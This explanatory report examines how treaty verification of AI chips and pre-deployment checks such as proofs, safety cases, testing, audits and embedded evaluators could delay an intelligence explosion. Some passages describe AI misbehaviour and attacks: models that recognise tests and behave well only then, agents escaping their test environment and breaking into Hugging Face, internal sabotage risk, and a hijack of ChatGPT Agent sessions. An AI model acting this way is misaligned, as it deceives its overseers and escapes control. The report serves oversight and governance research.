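Both plans begin with the chips, because they are easier to find than software or ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Another company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three make most of the memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new chips from production to a data centre.

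Governments would have to trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres. The difficulty depends on the size of the site. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgements alongside the time each group of H100s would need for a forbidden training run, assuming the chips achieve half their maximum speed at low precision.

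| Size of hidden cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | easy | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 H100s | probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | uncertain | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 H100s | may be quite difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 H100s | difficult | 2 years | 1,000 years |

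A country that cheated with a thousand chips might stay hidden and could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks, but the resulting model would still be weaker than today's best. To train something like Grok 4 in a reasonable time, the country would need either a site that other countries would probably notice or a way to train across many small sites.

Plan A predicts that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. At the end of 2025, the other 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, as many as in the Colossus 1 data centre. Smugglers took perhaps 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, so 98.5% may be optimistic.

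### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared data centres, inspectors have to make sure they stay there. Under MIRI's draft, each country updates its list of chips every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a camera can show only that a chip is in its rack, not whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

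One way to check that chips are serving customers rather than training a new model is to limit how fast they can exchange data. Chips exchange far more data in ordinary large-scale training than when they run a finished model for customers, so slow connections make that training impractical but still let the chips serve customers. This method works less well for reinforcement learning, because a model spends much of that training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

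Inspectors could also check a sample of the chips' work. The operator would record which programs its chips ran, with what data and what results, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces to see if the results matched. If 1% of the pieces were falsely recorded, rerunning 300 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors would also compare the declared programs with the total work the chips could have done, and if the programs accounted for only 70% of it, the operator would have to explain the rest.

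Checking compliance by rerunning programs is hard because the same program can give slightly different results on the same kind of chip. Reruns would also expose company secrets and private data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides have verified, which could run the checks without revealing what it was checking.

These methods measure how much computing is used, not how dangerous a system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a better rule might allow a system only after international experts accept the case that it is safe, but safety research is not advanced enough for that. A limit on the number of calculations is a rough substitute that inspectors can check.

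### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors also need a way to reach sites that nobody has declared. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, and allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year. But both the United States and China would have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as evidence of cheating.

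Whistleblowers may notice violations that inspectors miss, because a secret project needs engineers and some of them may fear what they are building. The draft would cancel secrecy contracts that stop them from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to them and their families. These protections would help least in a country where the police could reach whistleblowers before they could report or flee.

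### Would verification be ready in time?

Harack and colleagues conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. For example, governments could check whether large data centres exist, and on-site inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off. Checking what working data centres do would take a few years of serious effort and new monitoring equipment.

Plan A estimates that its audit equipment could be ready in one or two years. Secure features inside the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development, then another year or two to add the features to existing chips.

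Chan and colleagues' tentative extrapolation suggests that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If so, equipment that is ready in two years would arrive just after that, and secure chips would probably arrive well after. An agreement that started sooner would require either inspectors living at data centres or keeping many of the chips switched off.

### How a fixed limit wears out

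A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years developers need only 1/27 as much compute for the same capability. A run of 10^24 calculations then produces a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 when the agreement began.

The table shows how long the limits in MIRI's draft would last at different rates. The last column gives the time until one chip can achieve as much as 16 could when the agreement began. The limit on unmonitored chips would then have to fall from 16 to one to give the same protection.

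| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute needed for the same capability after three years | Time until a run at the 10^24 limit matches Grok 4's | Time until the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1/4 | 13 years | 5.9 years |
| 3x | 1/27 | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10x | 1/1,000 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 20x | 1/8,000 | 2.1 years | 11 months |

MIRI's draft uses the threefold rate, but the last row may be more accurate here. A limit becomes less effective through catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to match an existing model. MIRI's separate study estimated this progress at about 20-fold a year. However, researchers would probably find fewer improvements without very large training runs.

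Lowering the limits over time could offset improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the top limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 in three years. By then, inspectors would have to watch single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

That is why they want to restrict research. If a ban cut efficiency growth from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, it would take 34 years of progress, instead of less than six, for a training run at the limit to match Grok 4's. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of their jobs. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

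A ban would prevent some useful research, since a better training method for a dangerous model may also make a medical model cheaper to train. It would also be hard to enforce against a few people with ordinary computers, and a single discovery could matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year.

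A more drastic answer is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it. But people would lose the AI services they already use, and any hidden chips would become much more valuable.

Plan A instead accepts that the limits will lose their effect over time and tries to finish the safety work first. It estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, but this depends on algorithms improving slowly. If they improve threefold a year, in under four years the hidden chips could match what all the chips could do at the start (1.5% is one part in 67, and 3^3.8 ≈ 67).

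### Who would control a joint project?

A joint project could be safer than a race but still give a few people too much power. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They add that a government that automates its main functions needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. If one organisation had the only advanced AI, no rival could restrain the people who ran it.

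Members could reduce the danger by requiring several governments to approve each training run and each major use. They could also divide the digital keys needed to run the model. Every extra veto would slow the project, which is useful if the aim is delay but might tempt an impatient member to leave.

Agreed limits leave more developers independent, but they also put someone in charge. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could veto changes to the rules for the whole world. Under Plan A, several companies remain and everyone can use the resulting AI, but countries other than the United States and China have hardly any say, though they share in the benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good argument against the present race, but it doesn't show that two governments would use their power well.

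### What rivals have agreed so far

The main agreement between American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties or legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on the speed of development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

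The audits could still give companies and inspectors practice. But companies may not let evaluators publish their best evidence, as METR found at Anthropic, and rival states would have even more to hide from each other.

The United States and China have agreed only to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions about AI, but it is unclear from his remark whether the planned exchange took place.

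An incident channel is the kind of confidence-building measure that MIRI's staged plan begins with. It doesn't restrict chips, training or research, so it will delay an intelligence explosion only if it leads to an agreement that does.

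## Would checking systems before deployment delay an explosion?

Pre-deployment verification means checking that an AI system meets safety requirements before anyone uses it. This differs from verifying compliance with an agreement, where inspectors check what a country or company is doing. People use the term for mathematical proofs, written arguments that a system is safe, and tests. Any of these could delay an intelligence explosion, but only if developers have to complete them before using a system in their own research, because a check just before public release mostly delays customers' access.

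### Mathematical proof

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a developer would prove mathematically that a system is safe. The developer needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

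A proof covers every situation in the world model, including ones that no tester would think of. Engineers have so far produced such proofs only for small, well-defined systems. It took about 20 person-years to prove that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its designers specified. Frontier models are far more complex, and nobody can write an exact definition of harm for everything people might ask one to do. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically.

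AI has since become much better at writing proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer can check. Making proofs easier to write would help most with the software around a model. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through unknown software flaws, and a proof could rule out many flaws of that kind, though it would not show that the model itself is safe. If governments required a complete proof of safety before any use, they would in effect ban new frontier models until someone found a way to write such a proof.

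### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our research", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One smaller claim might be that the model is too weak to do serious harm, and another that monitoring would catch any sabotage. Reviewers then look for gaps in the argument.

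Writing everything down exposes the assumptions, but the argument still depends on every claim in it being true. With five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) noted that developers could also use safety cases when deciding whether to deploy a model internally. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in internal and external use, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4, so the outside review didn't delay that model.

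OpenAI now wants the argument to come earlier. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company said developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main rules:

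- Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a report attacking it, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.

These rules could delay an explosion because they apply before the model is finished. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can change the rules.

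### Testing

Testing is the most common check. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual process, in which evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, and the developer fixes any problems they find. The evaluators then test the model again before the developer decides whether to release it. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Developers' policies also provide for tests during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

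Tests can prove that a danger exists, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). About 90 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would fail at that rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A large developer could run that many, but the results would be weak evidence unless the tests resembled the agents' real work.

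The harder problem is knowing whether test results apply outside the settings tested, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR is very difficult. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate when researchers move from testing one model to testing several agents working together, which is how automated research would probably run.

Models can also recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then see a failure rate of 1%. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track this behaviour during training. Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks for the most capable models, as METR did.

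OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how outside testers found a serious problem that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a model that can use a computer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to the model, but it discovered two new security flaws later, when it tested the released version that customers were already using. The flaws at first seemed useless to attackers, but by combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time.

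### Why a check before release can miss an explosion

An intelligence explosion would depend on models that developers use themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. Developers could use a model for months to help build its successor before evaluators approved it for public release.

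The internal model may also differ from the one that evaluators test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often remove safeguards for their own staff, for example by using "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

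Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how current rules deal with internal use. First, it is often unclear whether the rules apply, because using a model to build the next one counts as both research and practical work. Second, assessments go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further every day in February and give it new tools. By March it could be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to require another assessment. Third, regulators depend on companies for information. They can ask for documents about a model only if they know it exists, and an unreleased model has no users to report problems.

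Even a well-written rule has to define when internal deployment begins. That is harder to date than a public release, because staff may start by trying out a model and gradually come to rely on it.

### What the law requires

The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison of three laws and a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Can it stop a deployment? | When does it apply? |
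|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the use is in the EU, but this is untested | Regulators can order a model off the EU market | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through confidential risk summaries every three months | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same way | No | From January 2027 |
| Federal bill | Developers would have to hand over code and model weights on request | Yes, but only outside the company | Not yet law |

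None of the laws in the EU, California or New York would require anyone outside a company to approve a model before its staff use it. The EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify. Even so, the EU's most detailed reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market. California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

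Companies can read such rules narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows the European and Californian laws, covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" those it has deployed internally.

Summaries every three months are also infrequent for a fast-moving technology. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to about a quarter of it within two reporting periods. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, the three months between summaries would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. The states require faster reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but these reports describe failures that have already happened.

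California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The threat of such lawsuits may make developers more careful, but a lawsuit filed after the event comes too late to stop an explosion.

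### Reports and audits

Governments would find it easier to act in time if they knew how much research AI systems were doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes on computing instead of people, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they try to undermine the work. The measures are meant to detect an "oversight gap", where the research needs more supervision than it gets. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so companies could report them to governments in confidence.

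Measures of automation can delay an explosion only if someone acts on them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such measures, but neither has proposed a level of automation at which it would limit its use of AI.

Outside auditors could check whether the figures are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

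Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when a company changes something the findings depended on, so that nobody relies on a January assessment of a model that has since changed. During an explosion, however, companies might make such changes so quickly that findings would expire before auditors had finished writing them up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can see its unreleased models. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give such evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

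Anthropic hosted six METR staff. They have desks, company equipment and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, conversations with lawyers or, in general, the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove confidential details in a few agreed categories. Those categories were broad enough for Anthropic to remove most of METR's best evidence about how fast research was speeding up.

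Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was less independent. It is paying Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against choosing anyone with other major business ties to the company being evaluated.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them:

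- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

This work is useful, but the evaluators have much less access than Altman promised. None of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff it hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. thezvi also points out that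 none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed sources who said OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't asking to approve full reports, and Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions.

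None of these evaluators has the power to stop a model. They could delay an explosion only by finding something that persuaded the company or a government to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a template, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants and can also order a plant to shut down.

### How much time would checks take?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the company's stricter security standards also caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research".

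The table shows what could happen if every new model had to pass an outside check before internal use. In this example, full automation of AI research is six models away, and each model takes four months to build before that point and a week after it. With returns to research of 1.39, progress then needs at least seven rounds to become ten times as fast. Except for the one-week check, the check lengths match real assessments: Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI.

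| Check before internal use | Time until full automation | Shortest time for a tenfold speed-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only before public release | 24 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 week | 25 months | 14 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 32 months | 49 weeks |
| 11 weeks | 39 months | 84 weeks |
| 4 months | 48 months | 129 weeks |

Checks before internal use would slow an explosion more than they would postpone its start. A one-week check in each round of development postpones full automation by only about six weeks in total, but doubles the time that the later speed-up takes, because the check stays the same length while everything else gets faster. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason to skip checks during the speed-up, when they would matter most.

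The real delays would probably be shorter. Developers could keep doing research with the previous model during a check, and evaluators could start before training ended. The assessments in the table were also broad studies, and deciding whether one model is safe enough to use might take less time. But a failed check would add the time needed to fix the problem.

AI could also speed up the checking while making it less reliable. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, said the agents' results were often wrong, hard to understand or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

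A developer could also avoid the checks by improving one model continuously and never calling it new. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring a new assessment when a model gains certain abilities, takes on certain kinds of work, or has used a set amount of inference compute. Of these triggers, regulators could verify inference compute most easily, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. GPT-6.2 Astra is one level below Critical for AI self-improvement.

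OpenAI has since suggested that all developers should have to pass shared checks before building more capable AI, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't include criteria for passing. Such a rule could delay the start of an explosion, because a developer that failed could not continue in private.

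### Would the rules favour the largest companies?

Safety rules can protect established companies from competition. A $5 million audit would hardly affect a company the size of Anthropic, but it would use up a tenth of the money of a start-up with $50 million. Large companies can also help write the standards. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favoured.

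Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. California's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a well-funded company with few customers could do advanced research without reaching that revenue. Chan and colleagues would instead apply the strongest requirements to companies whose systems are the best at AI research, whatever their size.

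Rules that kept out new competitors might themselves delay an explosion. In Gan's model, a race between two companies takes about ten months longer than one between three. But the remaining companies would have more power, and evaluators, with fewer clients, would risk more by offending one.
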